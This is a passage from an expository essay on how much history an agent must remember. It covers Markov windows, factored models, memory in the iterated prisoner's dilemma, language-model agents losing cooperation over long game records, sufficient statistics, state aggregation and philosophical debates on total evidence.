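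*Decision Making Agent Searching for Markov Models in Near-Deterministic World* (Matuz and Lőrincz, 2011) gives a larger example, the arcade game Ms. Pac-Man. Each ordinary dot in the maze is worth 10 points and disappears when Ms. Pac-Man eats it. The full state needs one bit for each of the 174 ordinary dots and 4 power dots, which allows about $4 \times 10^{53}$ combinations without counting the ghosts. A player who sees the whole screen can read these bits from it, but one who sees only the immediate surroundings has to remember which corridors she has cleared.

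However, Matuz and Lőrincz stress that the rule for each dot is very simple, since the dot vanishes when Ms. Pac-Man passes over it and otherwise stays. A *factored* model describes each rule separately, so its size grows with the number of dots rather than the number of combinations. They cite a planning method whose running time is polynomial in the size of such a description, though it only approximates the values of states. Adding facts to the state therefore takes much less computation when each fact changes in a simple way and affects few others.

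### Irreversible acts with late effects

Matuz and Lőrincz warn that an agent can make arbitrarily poor decisions if it ignores older events that still have consequences. Ignoring them is especially dangerous when nobody can undo an act and its effects take time to appear. For example, the signs of serious liver damage from a paracetamol overdose often appear only after a day or more.

Suppose a nurse visits a patient twice in one day. The patient is in pain both times and looks the same. Each dose of a drug brings relief worth 1 point, but two doses on the same day cause an injury that appears two days later and costs 100 points. A nurse with a chart gives exactly one dose and earns 1 point. A nurse who has no record, and doesn't know whether this is the first visit or the second, can only choose a probability $p$ of giving a dose each time. The expected total is

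$$2p - 100p^2$$

which is highest at $p = 0.01$, where it equals 0.01. Without memory, the nurse can therefore achieve only 1 percent of the benefit, and about 98 percent of patients receive no treatment at all.

This nurse knows all the rules, including how dangerous a second dose is. An agent with such knowledge can avoid irreversible harm without a memory by always refusing to take the risk. It does need a memory to take a risky but useful action once and then stop.

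A one-day window would be enough for this nurse, but some limits apply for much longer. Doctors restrict how much doxorubicin, a cancer drug, a patient may receive over a lifetime, because it causes cumulative heart damage. A short window can't track the lifetime dose, but a running total can.

A chart that records the hours since the last dose of each of ten drugs, up to 48 hours, takes less than 60 bits to store. But a table with the best action for every possible chart would need $49^{10}$, or about $8 \times 10^{16}$, entries. Hospitals manage without such a table because staff can check the limit for most drugs separately, much as a player can treat the dots in Ms. Pac-Man separately. Checking each drug separately becomes less reliable when drugs interact.

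Delays also cause trouble for an agent learning from experience which situations are good. In the simplest form of *temporal-difference learning*, the agent estimates a situation's value from the immediate reward and the estimated value of whatever it observes next. Singh and colleagues describe two situations that bring no immediate reward. Each leads to a different state, but the two states look alike. One state then yields 2 points and the other yields nothing. The method stores a single value for both states, so it rates the two starting situations equally, even though one reliably leads to 2 points. An agent can correct this by averaging the total reward that follows each situation, but it must then remember what it saw until the attempt ends.

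### Does dependence in text fade slowly?

In the examples so far, one old event decides what the agent should do. In written language, many distant symbols may each carry a little information about the next one. *Criticality in Formal Languages and Statistical Physics* (Lin and Tegmark, 2016) measured the mutual information between pairs of symbols at different distances. The data included 100 megabytes of Wikipedia, large collections of French text and English magazine articles, 5,727 notes of a Bach partita and about 178 million base pairs of human DNA.

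In all of these, the information declined roughly as a *power law*, which means that multiplying the distance by ten divides the information by about the same factor each time. In a Markov process with finitely many states, the decline is eventually *exponential*, which is far steeper at long distances because every ten additional steps divide the information by a fixed factor.

The reason lies in how a Markov process forgets. Let $M$ be the matrix of probabilities for moving from one symbol to the next. The probabilities for $\tau$ steps ahead are the entries of $M^\tau$. If every symbol can eventually follow every other and the process has no fixed cycle, these entries approach the long-run frequencies of the symbols, and the difference shrinks in proportion to $|\lambda_2|^\tau$, where $\lambda_2$ is the second-largest eigenvalue of $M$ and has an absolute value below 1. In the formula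 for mutual information, the terms proportional to this difference cancel, because probabilities must add up to one. The squared terms remain, so at large distances

$$I(\tau) \approx C\,|\lambda_2|^{2\tau}$$

for some constant $C$.

For example, suppose each symbol in a string of 0s and 1s matches the one before it with probability 0.95. Then $\lambda_2$ is 0.9, and two symbols 1,023 steps apart share about $2 \times 10^{-94}$ bits of information.

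Lin and Tegmark get a very different result from a text that grows like a tree. It starts with a single symbol, each symbol produces several new ones, and the last generation, read from left to right, forms the text. Suppose each symbol has two offspring, and each offspring matches its parent with probability 0.95. After ten generations there are 1,024 symbols. The first and last are 1,023 places apart in the text but only 20 steps apart in the family tree, ten up to the common ancestor and ten down, and they share about 0.011 bit of information. Shared information still declines exponentially with the number of steps through the tree, but that number grows only with the logarithm of the distance in the text, so the information declines as a power law of that distance. Real writing is loosely similar, since a book's subject influences its chapters and each chapter's subject influences its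 sentences.

Lin and Tegmark prove that the exponential decline also applies to hidden Markov models with finitely many states, under the same conditions. If the process has a fixed cycle or some permanent feature, such as the language of the text, the information may level off above zero, but it can't follow a power law. *Autocorrelations Decay in Texts and Applicability Limits of Language Models* (2023) restates these results and clarifies that the one about trees shows only that some grammars of this kind produce power laws, not that all of them do.

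Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from this mathematics. Bialek and colleagues report that Cover and King criticised earlier measurements of power laws in language in 1978, arguing that no Markov chain of any order could produce them. Bialek and colleagues reply that language may not be a Markov process, though they allow that the measurements may not have covered long enough distances to show the eventual trend. This caution is reasonable, since a Markov process that loses information about its past at several different rates can look like a power law over a limited range.

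The data for ordinary prose are also open to doubt. *Do Neural Nets Learn Statistical Laws behind Natural Language?* (2017) reproduces the result for Wikipedia but argues that the power law is unlikely to hold for natural language text in general. Lin and Tegmark note that most of the long-range information seems to come from formatting code in their Wikipedia sample and from poems in their French sample.

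Even a genuine power law measures only how much a distant symbol helps predict the present one when the forecaster knows nothing else. It doesn't show how much a forecaster gains from a longer window, because the symbols in between may already provide the same information. In a French book, a letter from the first page is evidence that the next word will be French, but so is the previous sentence. The power law is good evidence that no simple finite-state process produced the text, but weaker evidence that a model with a short window would predict it badly.

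Lin and Tegmark also calculate how many parameters it would take to fix the Markov model with a longer window. With four symbols, as in DNA, and a window of 1,000, the model would need about $10^{602}$ parameters, while the observable universe contains about $10^{78}$ atoms. An English model with a plain window would need more than $26^{100}$ parameters, or about $3 \times 10^{141}$, to close a bracket opened 100 characters earlier. Here too, the model could instead keep track of one fact, that a bracket is still open.

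### An opponent who remembers one round

An agent's own past can matter because other agents may remember it and act on it. The standard example is the *prisoner's dilemma*, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. With the usual payoffs, each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 points and the other player gets none. In a single round, a player always scores more by defecting, but in a repeated game, a player may cooperate now so that the other will cooperate later.

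Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, proved that a longer memory gives a player no advantage against a fixed opponent who remembers only the last round. As *Invincible Strategies of Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017) states the theorem, if the game continues indefinitely, then for any strategy with a longer memory than the opponent's, there is one with the opponent's shorter memory that leads to exactly the same scores.

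The proof works by averaging. Call the players Xavier, who remembers one round, and Yolanda, who remembers everything. Let $s$ be the outcome of the last round and $h$ everything before it. Xavier chooses move $x$ with probability $p(x \mid s)$, and Yolanda chooses move $y$ with probability $r(y \mid s, h)$. Because Xavier ignores $h$, the long-run chance of the pair of moves $x, y$ after outcome $s$ is

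$$\Pr(x, y \mid s) = p(x \mid s) \sum_h \Pr(h \mid s)\, r(y \mid s, h)$$

The sum depends only on $s$ and $y$, so it is a strategy with a one-round memory. If Yolanda used it instead, every outcome would follow every other as often as before. As *Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2021) explains, the players would then reach each outcome in the same share of rounds and earn the same payoffs. *Evolutionary Extortion and Mischief* (2013) offers the intuition that Xavier never notices patterns longer than his memory, so they can't influence what he does.

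Suppose Xavier plays *tit-for-tat*, copying Yolanda's last move, while she cooperates three times, defects once and repeats. She needs to remember three rounds to do this. In each cycle of four rounds, both players cooperate twice, she exploits him once and he retaliates once, so she averages $(3 + 3 + 5 + 0)/4 = 2.75$ points. She could instead defect with probability one half after a round in which both cooperated, and cooperate otherwise. Mutual cooperation would still occur in half the rounds, and exploitation and retaliation in a quarter each, so her average would again be 2.75. Counting to three gains her nothing. (She would do better still by always cooperating, which earns 3 points per round and requires no memory.)

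Press and Dyson used the theorem to show that some strategies based only on the previous round let a player claim an unfair share of the rewards, no matter how much the opponent remembers.

### When the opponent remembers more

The theorem implies that memory is useful only as far back as the opponent can react to, so a longer memory can help against an opponent who remembers more. For example, an opponent might retaliate only after three defections in a row. A player who repeatedly defects twice and then cooperates once never provokes this opponent and averages 4.33 points per round. But she has to distinguish her first defection from her second, which she can't do if she remembers only the last round. With that shorter memory, she can safely alternate between defecting and cooperating, which averages 4 points per round.

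More generally, Kang (2026) proves in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* that against opponents whose strategies depend only on the last $k$ rounds, some best response also depends only on the last $k$ rounds. This is because the last $k$ outcomes can serve as the states of an MDP. The prisoner's dilemma has $4^k$ such states, or 1,024 for five rounds and about a million for ten. A player can therefore enlarge her state to match her opponent's memory if she knows how long that memory is and can handle the extra states.

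Players often face more than one opponent. *Using a theory of mind to find best responses to memory-one strategies* (2019) provides evidence that remembering only one round puts strategies at a disadvantage in these settings, and that optimised strategies with longer memories can outperform them. In *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms*, Knight, Harper and colleagues (2018) simulated evolving populations, where successful strategies tend to spread, using 164 different strategies. Those with long memories and sophisticated behaviour outperformed many that do well in two-player games.

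This does not contradict Press and Dyson, because long-memory strategies in a population also meet each other. *From extortion to generosity* (2013) points out that the score of such a strategy against a copy of itself may depend on its memory. In the simulations by Knight and colleagues, some strategies evolved a "handshake" that helped them recognise their own kind and resist invaders. A player who forgets the handshake can't later use it to decide whom to trust.

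### When the opponent is a stranger

The theorem also doesn't show how Yolanda would find the simpler strategy that matches her own. *Evolutionary Extortion and Mischief* notes that before the game begins, she can't know which outcomes to average over. More generally, a player may need to remember only one round to respond best to a known strategy, but needs evidence from many rounds to work out an unknown one.

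If Xavier's next move depends only on the last round, his strategy consists of four probabilities, one for each outcome. Yolanda can estimate them by counting how many times he cooperated and how many times he defected after each outcome, which means keeping eight totals. If he may remember up to five rounds, she needs 2,048 totals, and it will take her much longer to see enough examples of each case.

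Kang designed AI agents that use the record of the game to guess, before each move, which of several strategies an unfamiliar opponent is following. The agent then simulates its own possible strategies against that one and picks the best. Kang instructs the agent's language model to use all the rounds so far, but to give priority to recent behaviour if the opponent seems to have changed strategy. Kang proves that such agents eventually come close to a *Nash equilibrium*, a situation in which no player could gain by changing strategy alone. The proof assumes, among other things, that the candidate strategies include the opponent's true one. If they don't, the agent may reach the wrong conclusion even with a complete record.

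### AI agents with longer and shorter records

A longer record can also make AI agents behave worse. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had copies of the same language model play each other in four repeated games for up to 500 rounds. They tested seven models and let them see between 0 and 80 past rounds. In 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation declined as the visible record grew. In the other 10, the players cooperated at least 95 percent of the time across the history lengths compared.

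The table shows some of their results. In the public goods game, each player decides whether to contribute to a fund that benefits everyone. In the trust game, a player can gain by trusting a partner who may not reciprocate.

| Model and game | 0 rounds | 1 | 2 | 5 | 20 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | 47% | 99% | 92% | 36% | 17% | 21% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, public goods | 0% | 73% | 75% | 50% | 13% | 4% |
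| Llama-3.3-70B, public goods | 3% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-3-12B, trust game | 1% | 0% | 51% | 45% | 20% | 10% |

Some memory was clearly useful, since most models rarely cooperated when they could see no history. But in many cases a record of one or two rounds led to far more cooperation than a record of 80. Players also earned less with the longer record. In the trust game, Gemma-3-12B's average reward fell from 8.59 with two visible rounds to 5.19 with 80.

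These results are consistent with the principle that a longer window never reduces the best reward an agent can achieve, because that principle assumes the world stays the same when the agent's memory changes. Here both players received longer records at once, so each also faced a different opponent. Even against a fixed opponent, an agent may use a longer record badly.

Liu and colleagues found evidence that the models used the record of past rounds badly. In the trust game, they kept the record at 80 rounds but replaced all except the last two with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models, so the record's length was not the main problem. The models seem to have reacted to old defections that a more forgiving player would have ignored. Reasoning step by step before each move often made this worse. In the most extreme case, Llama-3.3-70B,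 given an 80-round record, cooperated in every round when it answered directly but in only 7 percent of rounds when it reasoned first.

Liu and colleagues also trained one small model, Mistral-7B, on examples of reasoning about long-term consequences. With 80 rounds visible, the training raised its cooperation by 15 to 79 percentage points, depending on the game. Nearly all the training examples ended in cooperation, so the model may partly have learned to cooperate regardless of what the record contained. Still, the result suggests that a long record need not destroy cooperation. All seven models were open models much weaker than the strongest systems of 2026, and stronger ones may handle long records differently.

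Cooperating more can leave an agent worse off. When Liu and colleagues paired a copy of Llama-4-Scout that saw two rounds of history with one that saw 80, the copy with the shorter history cooperated 28 percentage points more often. Forgiving readily may help restore trust after an accidental defection, but it also makes the agent easier to exploit by a partner who defects on purpose.

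## Can a compact summary replace the full record?

Many of the agents in earlier examples failed because their windows were too short, but few of them needed their full history. One bit of memory would have been enough for the hidden lamp or the T-maze, and a running total is enough to enforce a lifetime limit on a drug. These examples suggest a weaker assumption than short memory, which is that an agent can discard its history if it keeps a good summary. Under this assumption, an event can matter however long ago it happened, as long as the agent can keep a compact record of what it still needs to know about it.

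### Updating from present credences

An agent that follows Bayes' rule never has to look up old observations. Like the mail robot in the first section, which needed only its current belief and the latest sensor report, the agent can update its *credence* in any hypothesis, meaning its degree of belief expressed as a probability, from its present credences and the new observation. It multiplies each credence by the probability of the new observation under that hypothesis, then rescales the results so that they add up to one.

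For example, suppose a coin lands heads either 70 or 30 percent of the time, and the agent starts out considering both equally likely. One head raises its credence in the 70-percent coin to 0.7. Two heads and a tail also lead to 0.7. The agent will respond to new tosses in the same way after either record, so it can throw the record away.

Credences are therefore a summary, but not always a compact one. If the answers to 20 yes-or-no questions may depend on one another, an agent needs about a million numbers to express its credences in every combination of answers. If a coin may have any bias between 0 and 1, the agent's credences about the bias form a curve, and a finite list of numbers can't describe every possible curve. Whether the agent can discard its history in practice depends on whether its credences have a short description.

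### When a fixed-size summary is exact

A summary of the data is a *sufficient statistic* for an unknown quantity if it leads to the same credences about that quantity as the full data would, whatever the agent believed at the start. *Summary Statistics in Approximate Bayesian Computation* (2015) gives this Bayesian definition alongside an older, usually equivalent one. The full data are always sufficient, as *Generalized Fisher-Darmois-Koopman-Pitman Theorem and Rao-Blackwell Type Estimators for Power-Law Distributions* (2022) points out, so the concept is useful only when the summary stays the same size as the data grow.

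If the order of the observations carries no information, the agent can always save some memory by sorting them by size and forgetting when each one arrived. Papadatos (2022), in *Order statistics from exchangeable random variables are always sufficient*, proves that this works for any exchangeable sequence. But the sorted list still contains as many numbers as the original record.

The Pitman–Koopman–Darmois theorem identifies the cases where an agent can do much better. Georges Darmois published a version in 1935, and Edwin Pitman and Bernard Koopman followed in 1936. Suppose the observations are independent draws from one distribution with an unknown parameter $\theta$. Under certain conditions, a sufficient statistic of fixed size exists only if the distribution belongs to an *exponential family*, which means that its probabilities have the form

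$$f(x \mid \theta) = g(x)\, \exp\Big( \sum_{j=1}^{m} \eta_j(\theta)\, T_j(x) - A(\theta) \Big)$$

This form is enough because the probability of a whole record is the product of the probabilities of its observations, and multiplying exponentials adds their exponents. The data therefore affect the agent's credences about $\theta$ only through the $m$ totals $\sum_i T_j(x_i)$ and the number of observations. More surprisingly, the theorem shows that essentially no other kind of distribution allows this.

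For a bell curve with unknown centre and width, the agent stores the number of measurements, their sum and the sum of their squares. After measurements of 4, 6 and 8, these are 3, 18 and 116. If the next measurement is 10, they become 4, 28 and 216. Similarly, the robot that has to learn where its moves lead on a grid of 25 squares needs 2,500 counts, one for each combination of starting square, direction and destination, whether it has made a thousand moves or a billion.

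*Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited* (2008) notes that the theorem fails if the range of possible observations depends on $\theta$, and gives the uniform distribution as the exception. If observations are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and an unknown maximum, the largest one so far is sufficient, although the distribution isn't in an exponential family. The theorem also requires the summary to depend smoothly on the data. Otherwise the agent could store all its observations in one endless decimal by interleaving their digits.

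*A New Look at the Classical Estimation Problem* (2026) describes a fixed-size sufficient statistic as a requirement that few families of distributions meet. But an agent that considers only finitely many hypotheses always has one, because it can store its credence in each hypothesis.

### A lighthouse that no fixed summary can locate exactly

Suppose a lighthouse stands one mile off a straight coast, at an unknown position $\theta$ along it, and sends out flashes in random directions. Detectors on the shore record where each flash lands. The landing points follow a *Cauchy distribution*, with density

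$$f(x \mid \theta) = \frac{1}{\pi\,(1 + (x-\theta)^2)}$$

After $n$ flashes, the density of the record is 1 divided by a constant times the product of the terms $1 + (x_i - \theta)^2$. That product is a polynomial in $\theta$ with roots $x_i \pm \sqrt{-1}$, so anyone who knows how the density varies with $\theta$ can recover every landing point, though not the order of the flashes. A summary that loses anything about the flashes except their order therefore loses information about the lighthouse. *Generalized Data Thinning Using Sufficient Statistics* (2023) cites the textbook version of this result, that the only sufficient statistic for Cauchy data is the data themselves in some order.

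The average is an especially poor summary here. If two flashes land at 0 and 10, a lighthouse at either point explains the pair almost seven times as well as one at the midpoint, 5. An agent that kept only the average can't tell this case from one in which both flashes landed at 5.

Other summaries do better. *Generalized Estimators, Slope, Efficiency, and Fisher Information Bounds* (2022) calculates that the median of 15 Cauchy observations is worth about as much as 10.8 full observations, so an agent that keeps only the median loses the equivalent of about four flashes. The agent could instead divide the coast into 10,000 short stretches and store a credence for each, which would locate the lighthouse about as precisely as their width allows. The theorem rules out exact summaries of fixed size for such data but leaves room for good approximate ones.

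Agents in unfamiliar situations usually have to use approximations. If the robot on the grid can't see which square it is on, it no longer knows which count to increase after a move. It has to consider many possible tables of counts, and the number of tables grows with the length of the record.

### What a practical agent keeps

Lu, Van Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit*, begin with the fact that an agent with limited memory and limited time per step can't store and reprocess an ever-growing history. They therefore let it act on an *agent state*, which it updates by a rule of the form

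$$X_{t+1} = f(X_t, A_t, O_{t+1}, U_{t+1})$$

Here $A_t$ is the action, $O_{t+1}$ the new observation and $U_{t+1}$ a random number the agent may use. They divide this state into three parts. The *situational state* summarises the agent's present circumstances, the *epistemic state* contains what it has learned about how its environment works, and the *algorithmic state* holds data for its calculations, such as its latest random choice.

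In a typical AI agent, a short window supplies the situational state. In a simplified version of DQN, the method that Ghosh and colleagues tested on pictures of clothing, this state is the last few observations. The epistemic state is the neural network's weights and a much longer, though still limited, store of recent experience for further training. As in the pole-balancing program, experience from long ago still affects the agent's choices through what it has learned.

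Lu and colleagues also show why a bounded agent generally can't retain everything it learns. If the agent knows it will face one of 1,000 familiar video games, about 10 bits are enough to identify which one. But a robot that may have to work in any physical setting would need an intractable number of bits to identify its environment, and its history may reveal more of those bits than the robot can store. Lu and colleagues propose that the designer choose an *environment proxy*, a simpler object that determines which information is worth keeping. For DQN, the proxy is a function that gives the value of each action in each situation, so the agent can discard any on-screen detail that doesn't affect those values. They acknowledge that an agent acting on a bounded summary can perform worse than one with unlimited memory.

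The designer has to choose the proxy before knowing which environment the agent will face. Alternatively, the agent could use its own experience to select the summary.

### Choosing a summary by its code length

In *Feature Markov Decision Processes*, Hutter proposed a way to do this. His comparison of window lengths for a sequence of coin flips is one application, but his method can compare any maps from histories to states, including the number of button presses modulo two or a running total. The agent applies each map $\phi$ to its history so far and chooses the one with the lowest cost:

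$$\text{Cost}(\phi) = \text{CL}(s_1 \dots s_n \mid a_1 \dots a_n) + \text{CL}(r_1 \dots r_n \mid s_1 \dots s_n, a_1 \dots a_n)$$

CL is a code length, the number of bits needed to record one sequence when another is known. The states take few bits to record if there are few of them and they can be predicted well from one another, and the rewards take few bits if they follow from the states. As in the coin example, extra states also add probabilities to record.

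This score can favour forgetting something important. Suppose a receptionist tells an agent each morning which of two rooms, chosen at random, its afternoon meeting will be in. The agent gains a point if it goes to the right room, and so far it has picked rooms at random. Including the receptionist's answer in the state adds 1 bit per day because nothing predicts the answer, but it also removes 1 bit per day because it makes the agent's reward predictable. These cancel, but the larger set of states requires more probabilities, so the map that ignores the receptionist scores better. An agent using that map finds the right room only half the time. In Hutter's coin example, remembering the previous flip improves the score because each flip affects two rewards.

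The problem comes from requiring states to predict one another. The agent only needs to know which room is better today, so it doesn't have to predict what the receptionist will say tomorrow.

### Grouping histories that are worth the same

Hutter (2014), in *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs*, shows that the states need not predict one another. Let $Q^*(h,a)$ be the total discounted reward that the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ after history $h$ and makes the best choices from then on. Suppose the agent sorts histories into groups so that, within each group, the value of every action differs by at most $\varepsilon$. It can then treat the groups as the states of an ordinary MDP, using averages over the histories in each group as the probabilities. Hutter proves that the best policy for this MDP loses at most

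$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

compared with the best policy that uses the full history. The result holds even if the sequence of groups is nowhere near Markov.

One of his examples has four observations in two groups, which are worth about 4.74 and 5.26 points if the discount factor is 0.9. One observation in the lower group gives the agent 0.24 points and an equal chance of being in either group next. The other gives no points but always leads to the higher group. The agent's chance of staying in the lower group therefore depends on which observation it made, and knowing only the group isn't enough to predict it. But both observations are worth about 4.74 points, so merging them loses no information about their value.

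An agent can learn the wrong action from a summary even when the histories it groups together share the same best action. Hutter gives an example with a poor state and a rich one. Action A gives 1/6 of a point in the poor state and 1 point in the rich one, and always leads to the poor state. Action B gives nothing in the poor state and half a point in the rich one, and leads to either with equal probability. If only the immediate reward matters, A is better in both states. But an agent that merges the states and tries each action for a while will choose B, because repeating A keeps it in the poor state, where it earns 1/6 of a point each time, while repeating B earns 1/4 on average.

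Hutter also calculates how many groups an agent needs. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the agent may lose up to $\varepsilon'$ in total, the number of groups for a set of actions $\mathcal{A}$ is at most

$$\left(\frac{3}{\varepsilon'(1-\gamma)^3}\right)^{|\mathcal{A}|}$$

With two actions, $\gamma = 0.9$ and a permitted loss of 1 point out of a possible 10, the bound is 9 million, which a computer can handle. With four actions, it is about $8 \times 10^{13}$. The bound applies to every world, no matter how complicated its rules are or how far back its causes lie.

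Hutter acknowledges the objection that an agent would have to know the value of each action to group histories by those values, and if it knew them, it could simply choose the best action. He replies that the theorem is useful if the agent searches through a rich collection of maps and at least one of them groups histories correctly. Such a map may still not be a summary in the sense used here, because the agent's next group can depend on details of its history that its present group doesn't record. Grouping histories in this way makes planning easier, but the agent may still have to keep the full history to work out which group it is in.

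Majeed (2021) extends this theory in *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* and describes the real world as one where an agent needs more than its latest observations to perform optimally. He attributes human success to a natural ability to filter out irrelevant information. His main conclusion is that agents can perform optimally in a huge range of environments if they have suitable ways of simplifying their experience. He also offers initial ideas for learning these simplifications.

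### A compact belief that depends on the entire history

The planner that Dobson and colleagues designed for decodable POMDPs does use a summary that it can update step by step. As mentioned earlier, it keeps a probability for each possible time of the decoder's last correct guess. More precisely, Dobson and colleagues count only some of the correct guesses, which they call *reveals*, and imagine that a hidden coin toss determines when a reveal happens. Let $w_q$ be the agent's probability that the last reveal was $q$ steps ago, and let $\phi_q(s)$ be the probability of state $s$ if that is so, which the agent can calculate from the observations and actions since then. Its actual belief is then

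$$b(s) = \sum_{q=0}^{L-1} w_q\, \phi_q(s)$$

where $L$ is large enough that a reveal has almost certainly happened within the last $L$ steps. The beliefs $\phi_q$ depend only on a window of length $L$, but the weights $w_q$ may depend on the entire history. Dobson and colleagues prove that the agent can calculate its new weights from the old weights, the window and the latest action and observation, so it can discard everything else. To keep the number of possible summaries finite, the planner rounds the weights.

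If a plan has 100 steps with at most 1 point of reward per step, the decoder is right at least half the time, and a loss of 1 point is allowed, their formulas give a window of 43 steps and up to 43 weights. With ten states, ten observations and four actions, the window and weights would fit in a few hundred bytes.

A plain window may have to be much longer than the one Dobson and colleagues use. They describe a problem in which the influence of an agent's starting belief fades over a number of steps proportional to the number of hidden states. The length of their window depends on how reliable the decoder is, but not on the number of states.

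A summary that takes little storage can still be hard to plan with. In the example with ten states, the window alone has more than $10^{111}$ possible contents. The planner also has to know all the probabilities that govern the world to calculate the weights, so the result applies when some facts are hidden but the rules are known, not when the agent is still learning the rules.

### Trails and folded pages

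An agent can also store its summary in its surroundings. A reader who folds down the corner of a page doesn't have to remember the page number, and the nurse in the previous section used a chart in the same way. If the summary is always in view, an agent that sees only the present can act on something that happened years ago.

In *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026) define an *artifact* as an observation that guarantees that some other observation came earlier. For instance, a folded page guarantees that someone once saw it unfolded. They prove that if a history contains an artifact, the agent can drop at least one observation from that history without losing any information about what it will observe next.

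They then tested learning agents in a simulated space of 13 by 13 cells, where each agent had to find a goal that it couldn't see from a distance. In some runs, a path was visible on the ground. When the shortest path was visible, an agent with 16 adjustable weights per action earned more total reward than one with 64 weights and no path. Other paths helped only in some cases. In another experiment, the path formed as the agents moved around, which is closer to leaving a trail. The agents had no instructions to use the paths as memory and learned to do so only because it led to more reward.

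However, the comparison between 16 and 64 weights is weak evidence about memory. The experimenters drew the shortest path, so it contained information that the agent had never gathered. Martin and colleagues also measure memory by the number of weights available for learning, not by how many past events an agent can recall. The experiments support the claim that features of the surroundings can reduce how much an agent has to store internally, but they don't show that an agent in an unfamiliar place would know what to write down.

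### Is it ever rational to throw evidence away?

Philosophers have debated a similar question about people. In *On the Application of Inductive Logic* (1947), Rudolf Carnap argued that anyone who applies probability to a real situation must use all the available evidence. This *requirement of total evidence* prevents cherry-picking. For example, someone who knows that a patient is 90 years old and a smoker shouldn't estimate the patient's life expectancy from age alone.

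Carnap's requirement doesn't explain why a person should want more evidence in the first place. The statistician I. J. Good gave a reason in *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967). Let $u(a)$ be the benefit of action $a$, and let $e$ stand for the possible results of an observation. Good proved that

$$\sum_e \Pr(e)\, \max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a) \mid e] \;\ge\; \max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a)]$$

On the left, the agent chooses after seeing the result, and on the right it chooses without seeing it. Looking can't reduce the expected benefit, because an agent that has looked can still take the action it would have taken anyway. The expected benefit increases if some possible result would lead the agent to a better choice.

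The same inequality gives the value of remembering. Suppose a driver hears on the radio each morning whether a bridge is closed, which it is on 10 percent of days. A detour adds 20 minutes to her trip, and driving up to a closed bridge adds 60. If she remembers the report, she takes the detour only when the bridge is closed and loses an average of 2 minutes a day. If she forgets it, her best policy is to try the bridge every day, and she loses an average of 6, so remembering saves her 4 minutes a day.

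Good assumed that evidence requires no resources and that the agent will respond to it according to Bayes' rule. His result also requires that nobody else react to what the agent knows, a condition that fails in games such as those Liu and colleagues studied. For a real agent, the assumption about resources matters most. If remembering the report took more than 4 minutes' worth of effort, the driver would do better to forget it.

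Gilbert Harman made such burdens central to his account of reasoning in *Change in View* (1986). He argued that people should not clutter their minds with the endless trivial consequences of their beliefs. He also thought that people rarely keep track of their evidence. They forget what led to a belief but keep the belief, much as a Bayesian agent keeps its credences. Harman considered this reasonable because a limited mind has better uses for its capacity.

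Harman recognized that this policy has a drawback. He discussed experiments in which psychologists gave people invented scores on a task and later told them the scores were fake. Many kept the opinions of their ability that they had formed from the scores. Harman suggested that they had forgotten what those opinions were based on, so they didn't know which beliefs to give up.

Numerical summaries have the same weakness. They are sufficient only for the hypotheses the agent had in mind when it chose what to keep. Suppose an agent stores running totals instead of 1,000 individual readings from two thermometers, then learns that one thermometer was broken. It can exclude the bad readings if it kept a separate total for each thermometer, but not if it kept only a combined total. Using Bayes' rule doesn't avoid this problem, because an agent that had considered a broken thermometer from the start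 would have needed the separate totals to keep its credences correct.

### Does rationality concern only the present?

Brian Hedden, in *Time-Slice Rationality* (2015), and Sarah Moss, in *Time-Slice Epistemology and Action under Indeterminacy* (2015), hold that what it is rational to believe now depends only on one's present mental states. On this view, past beliefs have no authority over present ones, so updating yesterday's credences by Bayes' rule is not a basic requirement of rationality. People's credences should fit the evidence they have now, including what they remember. Someone who has forgotten a piece of evidence isn't irrational for failing to take it into account.

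Time-slice rationality implies that the past can guide a rational person only through what she has retained, but not that retaining little is enough. The driver who has forgotten the radio report may reason perfectly well from what she still knows, but she will still find the bridge closed.

Frank Arntzenius described cases in *Some Problems for Conditionalization and Reflection* (2003) where updating from present credences goes wrong even though nothing has been forgotten. In one, the guardians of Shangri-La toss a fair coin to choose a traveller's route there. If it lands heads, the traveller goes through the mountains. If tails, the traveller goes by sea, and on arrival the guardians replace all memories of the sea with false memories of the mountains. The traveller knows these rules.

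Suppose the coin lands heads. The traveller is certain of this while walking through the mountains, but on arrival should give heads a credence of only 1/2, because the memories would be the same either way. Bayes' rule can't produce this change, since no amount of new evidence can lower a credence of 1. Although the traveller's memories are accurate, knowing that they might have been replaced is enough to make them unreliable as evidence.

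An agent that stores only a summary has a problem if that summary may have been damaged. Suppose it has stored the result of a coin toss as one bit, and there is a 10 percent chance that a fault has since replaced that bit with a random one. Its credence in the stored result should then be 0.95. Without the original record or a copy, it cannot check whether the fault occurred. Updating from present credences works only if the agent has good reason to trust them.

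### Not knowing what will matter

The hardest problem for summaries in unfamiliar situations is that the agent has to decide what to keep before it knows what will matter. Suppose it observes 1,000 independent yes-or-no facts, each equally likely to be true or false. Later its success depends on one of them, and beforehand it has no idea which. If it keeps a record of $m$ bits, the record can provide at most $m$ bits of information about all the facts combined. Answering a question about one fact correctly with probability $p$ requires at least $1 - H(p)$ bits about it, where

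$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2 (1-p)$$

To answer correctly with an average probability of $p$, the agent therefore needs $m \ge 1{,}000\,(1 - H(p))$.

| Chance of knowing the fact that matters | Bits the agent must keep |
|---|---|
| 60% | 29 |
| 75% | 189 |
| 90% | 531 |
| 99% | 919 |
| 100% | 1,000 |

No clever encoding can beat these figures. An agent that wants to be reliable has to keep nearly everything.

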